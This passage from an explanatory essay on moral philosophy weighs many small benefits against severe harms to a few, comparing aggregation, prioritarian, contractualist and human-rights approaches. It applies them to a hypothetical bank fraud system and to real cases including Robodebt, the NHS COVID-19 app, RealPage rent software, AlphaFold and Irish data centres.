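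| Compare the strongest claims one to one | Reject | At least £20,000 |

*The second and third rows weight money by income, with e = 1 and e = 2.*

### Adding up well-being

Philosophers who judge an action by its total results usually count well-being, not money. Income weights are a rough way to do this, but a £20,000 loss is too large for a fixed weight. With e = 1, each loss counts as

£30,000 × ln(£30,000 / £10,000) ≈ £33,000

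The losses then come to £33 million, and the system narrowly fails. It would pass with slightly more than eleven million customers instead of ten million.

Under full aggregation, enough small benefits can always outweigh a serious harm. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends this view by arguing that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one premature death. Norcross compares a series of progressively milder harms. One death is less bad than a great many severe mutilations, which are less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder injuries. Further down the series, many broken ankles are less bad than a larger number of sprains, which are less bad than a still larger number of headaches. If "less bad than" carries over from each step to the next, one death is less bad than enough headaches.

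Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step or deny that the steps combine. To reject a step, they have to name a harm so bad that no number of slightly milder ones could outweigh it. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) reaches the same conclusion in two steps. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since five of them would die on average. Those risks are better than five million day-long headaches, because most people would accept such a risk to avoid a day-long headache.

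The usual objection is that no one suffers the total. If ten million customers each go without £3, no one is £30 million worse off. Norcross replies that most people already accept trades of this kind. Few people think the US government must impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, even though it would save many lives and the main benefit of driving faster is convenience.

Norcross points out that the victims of higher speed limits include children, pedestrians and people who die from the extra pollution, so it isn't enough to answer that drivers benefit from the limits and accept the risk. The comparison is a strong challenge to anyone who thinks convenience can never justify a death. It is weaker evidence about the fraud system if the bank knows whose accounts it will freeze, because nobody knows in advance who will die because of faster traffic.

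### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. They give this extra weight to well-being itself, in addition to accounting for the fact that money does more for poor people. If this extra weight raises e from 1 to 2, each frozen account counts as a loss of £60,000, and customers would have to gain £6 each to justify the system.

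Giving extra priority to the worse off makes harming a few people harder to justify but does not rule it out. Someone who thinks that no number of £3 savings could justify ruining a trader will find that inadequate. Prioritarians can reply that limiting how far small benefits can be added together would be worse, since it could require society to forgo enormous total benefits to prevent one loss.

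The weighted result also depends on who is poor. Suppose the customers live on £10,000 each and the frozen accounts belong to people on £100,000. With e = 2, the customers' savings count as £270 million and the losses as only £2.25 million, so the system easily passes. Someone who holds the maximin principle, which always puts the worst-off group first, would approve the system even if each customer gained only a penny. Giving priority to the worse off therefore protects poor people, who may not be the people a particular system harms most.

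### Comparing one person with one person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rejects adding up many people's small claims to outweigh a few people's large ones. Under his theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so they cannot pool their complaints.

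In Scanlon's best-known example, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and waiting until it ends would mean another hour of shocks. Scanlon expects readers to agree that Jones should not have to wait, however many people are watching. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that this appeal to common moral convictions would succeed.

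In the fraud system, the comparison is between one trader's £20,000 and one customer's £3. The trader has the stronger complaint, and would still have it if there were a billion customers.

This method has trouble when both sides face serious harm. Suppose the bank can fix only one of two faults. One will cost 1,000 people £20,000 each, and the other will cost ten million people £19,000 each. People in the smaller group have the strongest individual complaints, so the bank would have to let the larger group lose £190 billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* discusses a similar case, based on Derek Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for 100 years or a million people suffer it for one day less.

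Some contractualists accept the verdict. Others reply that complaints of nearly equal size count as equal, and break the tie by counting the people on each side. They need a tie-breaker even when the harms are identical, as when a lifeguard can reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one. If the lifeguard tosses a coin, each of the five can object that the choice would have been made the same way without her. But treating £19,000 and £20,000 as equal ignores a £1,000 difference that would matter a lot to the person who lost it.

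Parfit proposed a larger change. He would let people pool their complaints but give stronger claims to those who are worse off. In one of his cases, everyone faces 100 days of pain, and the choice is between sparing one person all 100 days and sparing everyone, including her, ten days. Comparing individuals' complaints one by one favours sparing the one person, even if a million others could each be spared ten days. Parfit thought this was clearly wrong. His alternative would bring contractualism much closer to prioritarianism, and critics say it gives up what made contractualism distinctive.

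### Counting only claims that are large enough

Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, is an attempt to avoid both extremes. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. One then adds up the claims that count, weighted by strength, and satisfies the claims on the side with the larger total.

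Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that a smaller claim counts against a stranger's larger one if the person who has it could permissibly put it first, when she gives her own interests as much extra weight as morality permits. A person may use her own resources to avoid paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

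Voorhoeve developed the principle for health care, but the test also works for the fraud system. A customer would be wrong to let a stranger lose £20,000 in order to keep £3, so the customers' claims do not count. If customers stood to gain £5,000 each, they could probably insist on keeping the money, and the claims of 5,000 such customers, worth £25 million in total, might outweigh those of the traders. The threshold is hard to find because people disagree about how selfish morality lets them be, and a threshold of £500 would lead to very different decisions from one of £5,000.

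Many people's judgements seem to fit this view. In an online survey of 532 people, 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over a young adult's life but that no number of one-day headaches could. Another 31% said that neither could, and 4% said that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve cautions that people interested in the subject were probably over-represented.

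Critics say that, under this view, adding an option that nobody will take can change which option is chosen. Suppose one can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger, and the view favors saving the billion. If saving one person's life becomes a third option, the lost fingers no longer count, because they are too minor to compete with a death. The thousand cases of paraplegia still count and outweigh the death, so the view now favors preventing the paraplegia.

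Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way. Someone with a spare room may decline to take in an asylum seeker. If she has promised the room to a friend, she may no longer keep it empty only for her own comfort, but she may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The promise changes what she does even though the friend never gets the room.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also objects that public health systems treat minor ailments while some patients die for lack of resources. Voorhoeve answers that treating colds can prevent rare but serious complications, and that people may pay more towards a system that covers common complaints. Neither reason applied when the US state of Oregon set priorities for publicly funded care in 1990. Officials ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged.

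### Horton's case against limited aggregation

Joe Horton has raised the most serious objections to limited aggregation. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains one of them with two hospital wards and enough resources for only one. Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a thousand people about to lose a finger. Under limited aggregation, lost fingers don't count against a death, so Ward A should get the resources. Then 100 people facing paraplegia join Ward A, and five people about to lose a limb join Ward B.

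Ward A has gained more patients, and they face worse harm. Yet in some versions of the view, the five limbs now outweigh the death, so the fingers count again. The thousand fingers then outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia, and the resources go to Ward B. Hart agrees that this would be devastating, but avoids it by comparing the most similar harms first. The lost limbs are then weighed against paraplegia, nothing outweighs the death, and Ward A still gets the resources.

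The drawback of this solution is that combining groups can reverse the result. Taken separately, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. But the death and the paraplegia together outweigh the lost limbs and fingers together. Hart accepts this because the claims affect one another, as footballers in a team do, so the better team may consist of weaker players.

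Horton's later argument is more troubling for data-driven systems, because they make the same small decision millions of times. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* restates it with headaches and tiny risks of death. In the fraud example, suppose protecting one more customer saves her £3 but creates a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone else will lose £20,000, an expected loss of £2. Protecting her seems permissible, because refusing every such risk would rule out much of ordinary life, including driving to fetch someone an aspirin. But if the bank repeats the decision for ten million customers, about 1,000 people will lose £20,000 each, and the bank will have created the system that limited aggregation forbids.

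Wu shows that the problem arises even without risk. Suppose saving 20 arms outweighs saving a life, and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving an arm, but saving any number of fingers never outweighs saving a life. A rescuer who follows these rules one day at a time makes the following choices.

| Day | Saves | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
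| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

The opposite choice each day would have saved exactly twice as many lives, arms and fingers.

Wu replies that a series of permissible choices need not lead to a permissible result, and argues that the assumption fails in other cases too. Nobody has to give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that one stranger gains a dollar. But someone who could give an enormous number of strangers a dollar each at a total cost of one dollar should do so, even though this only repeats the same small sacrifice many times.

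The reply shows that limited aggregation is not the only view with this problem. It leaves open whether an official should judge the single decision or the whole series. For the fraud system, it is better to judge the whole series, because the bank adopts one rule for all its customers and can predict the result. If officials judged each decision separately, a company could get any harmful programme approved by splitting it into small enough pieces.

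### Known losers and small risks

Suppose the system instead freezes accounts at random, so that each of the ten million customers gains £3 and runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing £20,000. Each customer's expected gain is £1, but about 1,000 of them will each lose nearly £20,000. Philosophers distinguish between judging each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante assessment) and judging how people's lives turn out (ex post assessment).

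Once it is known who is harmed, the losers have the same complaint as before, but relying on that complaint would forbid almost everything. Driving in a large city, for example, is certain to kill someone, and the victim's loss will exceed anyone else's inconvenience from a ban.

In an ex ante comparison, each customer decides only whether £3 makes up for the risk. With an income of £30,000, no savings and e = 1, she should value the risk at about £3.30 and refuse. If she could insure against the loss for £2.50, she should accept and would come out 50p ahead. Adding up everyone's well-being also gives a break-even figure of £3.30. The two methods agree when everybody faces the same risk, which leads some critics to ask what contractualism adds.

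The two methods differ when risks and benefits fall on different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, where falling debris could kill him. Contractualists can reply that Jeb gains from living in a society that lets people pursue their own goals, even if he gains nothing from air travel. This reply is reasonable if, overall, he imposes about as much risk on others as he bears. It is less convincing for someone whose data appears in a dozen risk-scoring systems and who uses none of them.

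Ex ante assessment can also favour a known person too strongly. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) compares saving one Californian from certain death with saving 800 New Yorkers who will otherwise die after being chosen by lottery from eight million. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the standard ex ante version of limited aggregation treats their claims as too weak to count and favours saving the Californian. Francis regards this as plainly wrong. But ex post assessment can forbid vaccinating 100 million children against a serious disease if the vaccine has a one-in-a-million risk of killing each child, even though vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand.

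Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, draws a distinction that matters particularly for data-driven systems. In one case, releasing a dust cloud over California will kill exactly one person, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can detect in time. In the other, a truly random wheel will pick the victim. In both cases, an observer would put each Californian's odds of dying at one in 40 million. But in the dust case, one particular person is already certain to die if the dust is released, and Steuwer holds that her complaint counts in full. With the wheel, nobody faces more than a tiny risk, so every complaint is small.

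Not everyone accepts that this difference matters. Norcross finds no moral difference between a law to execute two people whose names officials will draw tomorrow and a law to execute two people whose names they drew a few minutes ago. The philosopher Michael Otsuka likewise thinks it is better to make one man lose a leg than to use either the dust or the wheel.

On Steuwer's view, much depends on how a system fails. If it freezes the account of anyone whose records a data broker has merged with a criminal's, then which 1,000 people will lose is already settled before the bank switches it on. If the bank tells customers they each run a 1 in 10,000 risk, that figure reflects only its ignorance of who will be harmed, because most of them run no risk and 1,000 are certain to lose. Errors in data-driven systems often follow patterns in the data, so they are usually more like the dust case than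 the wheel case. The bank can therefore look for merged records before the launch.

Even if the decision to take a risk was fair, learning who will be harmed can change what is permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm compares two policies for ambulances. Many people would let drivers speed if that saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if five patients would die because the driver stopped. Similarly, a bank that discovers which accounts it has wrongly frozen can't justify keeping them frozen by pointing out that the risk of error was reasonable beforehand.

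### When the losers get their money back

Suppose the bank collects £2 from each customer and pays each trader £20,000. The customers still gain £1 each and the traders lose nothing, so the system is acceptable under every method in the table. The compensation test from cost-benefit analysis requires only that such payments be possible. The one-to-one comparison requires the bank to make them, because a trader without compensation has a complaint worth £20,000, while a customer who has to contribute to it has a complaint worth only £2.

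An analyst who looked only at the total amount of money would instead advise the bank to keep the system and skip the compensation, because the payments are transfers that cost something to administer.

Promised compensation may not reach everyone who lost money, or may arrive too late. If only 600 of the 1,000 traders discover the error and complete the claim forms, the other 400 still lose £20,000 each. Traders who are paid late may already have gone bankrupt or been evicted, which £20,000 will not undo. Automatic repayment is therefore better than a claims process when the bank can identify the losers from its own records.

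Money can't fully compensate for some harms. A person who dies can't receive a payment, and no sum gives a child back the years she spent in care because of a false risk score. The value of a statistical life can't be used to set compensation for these harms, because it applies only to small risks. Paying everyone beforehand for bearing a risk can be fair if they know about it and can refuse. Once it is clear who will suffer an irreversible harm, money can at most support that person or her family, so the only full remedy is to prevent the harm.

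### Severity and the rule against offsetting

The human rights approach starts from harms that people have a right not to suffer. The main standard for companies is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. It judges severity by

- scale, meaning how grave the harm is
- scope, meaning how many people suffer it
- irremediability, meaning how far it is impossible to restore the victims to their earlier position

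A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, including any that would become irreversible if it waited. It may not use good works to offset a failure to respect human rights in its own operations. Human rights assessors apply similar reasoning when some people benefit and others are harmed, so the £30 million that customers save cannot offset a violation of a trader's rights.

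Whether the approach protects the traders depends on what happened to them. Losing customers to a better competitor would cost them money without violating a right. Having their only source of income frozen for months, with no explanation or appeal, could threaten their rights to property, an adequate standard of living and a fair procedure. That harm would be serious in scale, with a scope of 1,000 people, and mostly reversible if the bank acted quickly.

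Numbers still matter in this approach, because scope measures how many people are harmed, though not how many benefit. A company could therefore decide to help 1,000 victims before ten, but could not use cheaper payments to justify either group's losses. The principles provide no formula for combining the three dimensions, so two assessors can reasonably disagree about whether a moderate harm to 100,000 people is more severe than a grave harm to 50.

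The rule against offsetting also has limits. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, but governments may restrict others, including privacy, for purposes such as preventing crime if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Whether a restriction is proportionate depends partly on how much the public gains. When both sides have rights at stake, as when a health database could save some patients and expose the records of others, the rule does not settle the matter, and decision-makers must again consider whether and how the number of people affected should count.

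The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has adapted these ideas to AI in a method called HUDERIA, which covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Its Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and a more detailed model for analysing risks in context a year later, according to the organisation's *HUDERIA* page. Countries that join its AI treaty may use the method, adapt it or develop their own. In its guidance, the Council of Europe (2026) offers HUDERIA to companies as well as public bodies.

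HUDERIA considers scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Adding probability is sensible, but an assessor has to specify which event it refers to. In the random version of the fraud system, each customer has a 0.01% chance of losing £20,000, while the chance that the system will ruin somebody is practically 100%. An assessor who multiplied £20,000 by 0.01% would record a £2 harm and leave out the 1,000 ruined traders. The record should therefore give both the risk to each person and the expected number of victims.

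### When the harm is diffuse and the benefit concentrated

The harms can also be small and spread over many people, with large benefits to a few. In this example, data brokers sell phone numbers to advertisers, and the unwanted calls cost ten million people £3 each in lost time. The 1,000 brokers gain £20,000 each. The net loss is £10 million, which counts against the trade. The loss is larger when measured in well-being, because an extra £20,000 for someone who already has £30,000 is worth only about £15,000 on the earlier scale.

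The methods that protected the traders now seem to protect the brokers. A broker's £20,000 outweighs anyone's £3 in a one-to-one comparison, and the £3 losses are too small to count under limited aggregation. It would be strange if a principle meant to prevent exploitation allowed a few people to profit by taking a little from everyone.

Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that small harms add up within one person's life. If 1,000 similar trades each cost the same ten million people £3, each person loses £3,000, which may well be large enough to count against £20,000. The losses then total £30 billion, against gains of £20 billion. This answer requires assessors to judge the trades together, because each would pass if judged alone.

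It does not help with a one-to-one comparison, because £3,000 is still less than £20,000. Contractualists need to reply instead that people can reject a principle for reasons other than its effect on their well-being, such as that it treats them unfairly or shows them no respect. Someone whose number a broker sells without asking can say that the broker had no claim to that income. This is persuasive, but it moves the argument from the size of the effects to who is entitled to what.

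A policy with the same figures can be good. Suppose a government takes £3 from each of ten million taxpayers, spends £10 million on administration and gives £20,000 each to 1,000 flood victims who each have £10,000 left. With e = 1, the grants are now worth about £33 million, more than the £30 million they cost. The flood victims differ from the brokers in how badly off they would be without the money.

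### Who organises, and what assessors hear

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests their members share. If every customer gave 10p, they could fund a £1 million campaign against the brokers. But each customer would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they paid, and one person's 10p makes no noticeable difference. Small groups find it easier to organise because each member has more at stake. A company that stood to make £20 million could expect to profit from funding a £1 million campaign alone if the campaign raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

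Olson also explained that some larger groups succeed by offering members something outsiders cannot get, such as legal advice or insurance, and using part of the fees for lobbying. A trade association can do this for 1,000 brokers, but the 1,000 traders with frozen accounts, who have just as much money at stake, probably do not know one another.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classified policies by how people perceive their costs and benefits.

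| | Benefits spread over many | Benefits go to a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

The data brokers are an example of client politics, in which a small group seeks a favour and the people it burdens hardly notice. The fraud system is an example of entrepreneurial politics. Wilson expected the few people burdened by such a policy to resist it strongly, so it would pass only if a skilled campaigner, such as a politician or journalist, roused public support.

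That prediction assumes the people harmed know that others are being harmed for the same reason. A trader who receives a message about "security checks" may think hers is an isolated case. The bank saves money on fraud and employs people to deal with regulators. The fraud system could therefore be adopted with as little opposition as a favour to a client, even though its harms fall on a few people.

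This distorts the evidence that reaches an assessor. Suppose a regulator holds a consultation on the brokers and receives 400 responses from them, some with professional estimates of lost jobs, and 50 from the public. The count depends on who had a reason to write rather than on how many people the trade affects. The brokers' evidence is also better, since they can document each lost sale, while few people record how long they spend on unwanted calls.

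Assessors can correct for this by using different methods for diffuse and concentrated effects. A random survey of 2,000 people would give a good estimate of the time lost to unwanted calls, but it would have only an 18% chance of including any of the traders, who make up about 1 in 10,000 of the population. To find them, the regulator would have to search the bank's records of frozen accounts and contact the account holders.

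## Five deployments compared

Invented examples such as the fraud-detection system have exact figures, but the figures for real deployments are incomplete and often disputed. An Australian benefits scheme harmed some people badly in the hope of saving everyone else a little money, and American rent-setting software cost millions of tenants a modest sum each. A contact tracing app in England and Wales sent many people requests to stay at home to protect others. A free database of protein structures helped researchers who paid nothing for it, and the benefits and harms of AI data centres often fall in different places.

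### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. This method is inaccurate for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have claimed too much. If people in her position could not explain the difference, the government decided that they owed it money.

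*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the most recent settlement, records that the government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and reducing later benefits. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, or about $14 a year for each Australian.

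Officials knew about the main flaw before the scheme began. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated it, government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging income might not be lawful. The next year's Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Ministers therefore approved the savings without weighing them against the risk that the debts were wrong. The Commission concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the start of 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

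The government repaid what it had collected and paid another $112 million under a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. This led to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million in 2026. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, including a $35 million commission for the company that funded the case. Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or submit evidence for a larger sum. People who became mentally ill after someone close to them died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services promised legal changes to stop the payments from reducing anyone's benefits.

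About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). At least 308,000 of the 433,000 will therefore get nothing from the second settlement. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it.

The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That matches the sum of all the unlawful demands and both settlements, so it probably includes about $1 billion that the government demanded but never collected. Cancelling those demands cost taxpayers nothing, because nobody owed the money. Taxpayers' actual loss is up to $660 million in settlements, plus the cost of running and investigating the scheme.

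### The NHS COVID-19 app

The National Health Service launched its contact tracing app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Phones that came near each other exchanged random codes by Bluetooth. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app alerted people who had spent enough time close to that user and asked them to isolate.

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's use up to the end of 2020. About 16.5 million people used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million alerts. The researchers used two methods to estimate the cases and deaths it prevented. A model based on the number of alerts, the share of recipients who were infected and how much recipients changed their behaviour gave 284,000 cases and 4,200 deaths. A comparison of neighbouring areas with different levels of app use gave 594,000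 cases and 8,700 deaths.

The first method depends on assumptions about how many people obeyed the alerts. The second could overstate the effect if people in areas with more users were also more cautious in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for differences such as poverty. Kendall, Ferretti and colleagues (2023) later estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

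The burden fell mainly on people who isolated. Only about 6% of those alerted later tested positive, so most stayed at home without having caught the virus. If every alert in 2020 led to ten days at home, people gave up 17 million days, or about 4,000 days for each death prevented on the lower estimate. At £100 a day, that is £400,000 per death prevented. Britain usually values preventing a death at about £2 million, so the app appears worthwhile even if the true cost of a day was several times higher. However, most people who died of COVID-19 were old, so valuing the years of life saved instead would narrow the gap between benefit and cost.

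An office worker could often isolate at little cost, while a cleaner might lose two weeks' wages. The government offered £500 to people on low incomes who had to isolate, but until December 2020 people alerted only by the app could not claim it. In one week of July 2021, the app sent almost 690,000 alerts, and employers complained of staff shortages. The government responded by making the app alert fewer contacts of people without symptoms.

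Officials had given more attention to privacy. They abandoned an earlier version that would have stored contact data centrally, partly because it worked poorly on iPhones. They replaced it with a system from Apple and Google that matched contacts on users' phones. This protected users' privacy but prevented researchers from following individuals to see who isolated and who lost income.

### Rent-setting software

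RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Large landlords supplied private information about their leases, including the rents tenants had agreed to pay, and the software used it to recommend prices to competing landlords in the same area. Landlords could reject recommendations, but the software also had a setting that accepted them automatically.

Economists disagree about how much this cost tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated that coordination between landlords added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated $70 a month and $3.8 billion in 2023. The Council had a political interest in the result, because the same administration was suing RealPage when it published its estimate. But even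 the lower estimate is a large transfer from tenants to landlords.

The loss is spread over millions of households, but $840 a year is a lot for a poor tenant. A landlord with 50,000 apartments would gain $42 million a year at the same rate. Most of the tenants' loss is a transfer to landlords, but as with the routing monopolist, society also loses when high rents leave homes empty.

RealPage argued that its software helps landlords respond to the market and can recommend lower rents as well as higher ones. The evidence partly supports this, as Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords using such software cut rents faster when demand fell, which helps tenants and fills empty homes. Their $25 estimate is for the extra margin from coordination. Landlords could give up that margin and still use software to track demand.

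Tenants could see that their rents were rising but not why. The Justice Department had reviewed RealPage's purchase of its largest competitor in 2017 and allowed it. The wider public learned how the software worked in October 2022, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation. Tenants began suing within days, and the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024.

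In October 2025, tenants' lawyers announced settlements worth more than $141 million with 26 landlords and property managers. That is about $34 for each of the 4.2 million homes, before legal fees. The next month, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department that bars it from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Tenants would benefit if these limits stop the coordination, but the agreement does not refund rent already paid.

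### The AlphaFold protein database

A protein's shape helps determine what it does, but finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence. In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of more than 350,000 predicted structures. A year later they expanded it to over 200 million.

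The AlphaFold database has had more than three million users in over 190 countries. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, mostly with public money, and had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive. Most of those scientists could not have known that their data would later be used to train an AI system.

The benefit of the AlphaFold database is the value of what researchers learned or did sooner because they had its predictions. Some estimates exaggerate this value. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, has suggested that the database did the equivalent of a billion years of doctoral research, since working out one structure could take a student four or five years. A similar calculation, at $100,000 per structure, gives $20 trillion. Both figures include all 200 million proteins in the database, most of which scientists would never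 have tried to measure without AlphaFold.

An evaluation by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, comes closer to measuring this. Researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, which suggests the predictions helped with laboratory work instead of replacing it. However, laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may have been more productive anyway, and a comparison can only partly adjust for this. Any better treatments that result from the additional structures can also take more than a decade to reach patients.

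Few people appear to have lost anything, although some scientists had built careers on methods that AlphaFold overtook. A wrong prediction can also waste months of work. In *Nature Methods*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data from 102 crystals and found that even some high-confidence predictions were wrong in places. The database gives users some warning by showing a confidence score for each part of a structure. DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts on risks, including misuse, before releasing the predictions. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm, if any, the database has caused.

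### Data centres in Ireland

Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and almost all of their capacity is in or near Dublin. The government commissioned KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026) to estimate what the country gains from them. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment stressed in its announcement of the report, *Minister Burke publishes report on the economic value of data centres* (2026), that data centres underpin over €100 billion of economic activity and 875,000 jobs.

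The number of jobs depends on how far from the building one counts.

| What the figure covers | Jobs |
|---|---|
| People who work in data centres | About 3,200 |
| The above, plus jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending | 8,316 |
| The above, plus construction and the jobs it supports | 19,472 |
| Jobs in six sectors "enabled" by data centres in Ireland | 876,000 |

*All figures are for 2024. The first is the 39% of operational jobs that KPMG classes as direct.*

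The last figure is a poor measure of the benefit. KPMG estimated how much of the work in six sectors, including health care, shops and transport, relies on data centres in Ireland. Part of a nurse's job counts if the hospital keeps its records in a data centre. The same method would credit many of the same jobs to electricity, roads and water, and the shares would add up to far more than the whole economy. KPMG says this part of its work illustrates "magnitude rather than precise attribution" and that its report is not a cost-benefit analysis.

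A more relevant question is what Ireland would lose by building fewer data centres. The Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs’* reported KPMG's estimate that Ireland could lose up to 94,000 jobs and €1.6 billion a year in employment taxes by 2030 if it limited development. These figures match six years of 2% annual growth in the jobs and taxes that KPMG linked to fast connections with Irish data centres, so they appear to assume that all such growth would stop if capacity did not keep up with demand. Some companies might instead use existing capacity more efficiently or move less urgent work abroad.

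In *How we all pay for Big Tech*, Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie (2026) argue that KPMG's method is flawed and exaggerates the benefits. They agree with KPMG on direct employment, which they put at 3,300 permanent jobs. KPMG points out that Ireland has little heavy industry, so data centres take a larger share of its electricity than they do in Germany. Fearon and colleagues reply that German carmakers employ about 400,000 people directly and use only 3% of the country's electricity.

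Some of their own comparisons are also weak. They calculate that a data centre job uses 1,529 times as much electricity as a job in health and social care. But most of a data centre's value comes from its computers, so electricity per worker is a poor measure of whether the electricity is well spent. They also estimate that the capital invested in data centres between 2019 and 2024 could have built nearly 50,000 homes, but American technology companies would probably not have spent that money on Irish housing. Their argument is stronger for builders and electricians, who are scarce and cannot work on a data centre and a house at the same time.

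Estimates of data centres' water use differ because they include different uses. KPMG reports that data centres use about 0.13% of the public water supply. Fearon and colleagues also count indirect use, and estimate a total of 126 million litres a day. They compare this total with only the direct use of 340,600 homes, which makes the data centres' use look larger by comparison.

Fearon also estimated the effect on electricity bills in an earlier report. When data centres raise demand, gas plants set the wholesale price more often, and every buyer pays that price. According to CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres*, this cost the average household €360 between 2015 and 2023, or €40 a year, and €715 million in total. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* puts the cost to the poorest households at €209 during the energy crisis of 2021 to 2023. Part of this money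 is a transfer to power companies, but poor households feel the loss more than the companies' owners feel the gain. The estimate depends on what the grid would have looked like with fewer data centres. KPMG notes that data centre operators sign long contracts that help finance wind and solar farms, which can lower prices later.

Households also share the cost of the grid. In *Do data centres pay their own way?*, the economist Lynch (2026) has no doubt that data centres impose massive costs on the power system, but finds no simple answer to whether they pay enough to cover those costs.

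The tax figures leave out corporation tax, which may be the largest item. KPMG's €280 million for 2024 covers taxes on employment from building and running data centres. The Irish Examiner's *Irish data centres 'demonised' despite their 'critical role' in ICT sector* describes a study by Jim Power and Gerard O'Neill that credits data centres with a critical role in Ireland's large corporation tax receipts. Technology companies pay much of that tax, but they came to Ireland for several reasons, and some of their recorded exports come from assets they keep there for tax purposes. Nobody has established how much of the revenue would disappear without the data centres.

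The government department that paid for KPMG's study also chaired its steering group. The Irish Times' *Department of Enterprise denies trying to ‘predetermine’ conclusions of data centre study* (2026) reports that officials asked for changes so that the report would present a "strong narrative" in favour of data centres after 2030. The department denies trying to decide the conclusions in advance. Fearon and colleagues are not neutral either, since they want a halt to new data centres.

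### Data centres in the United States

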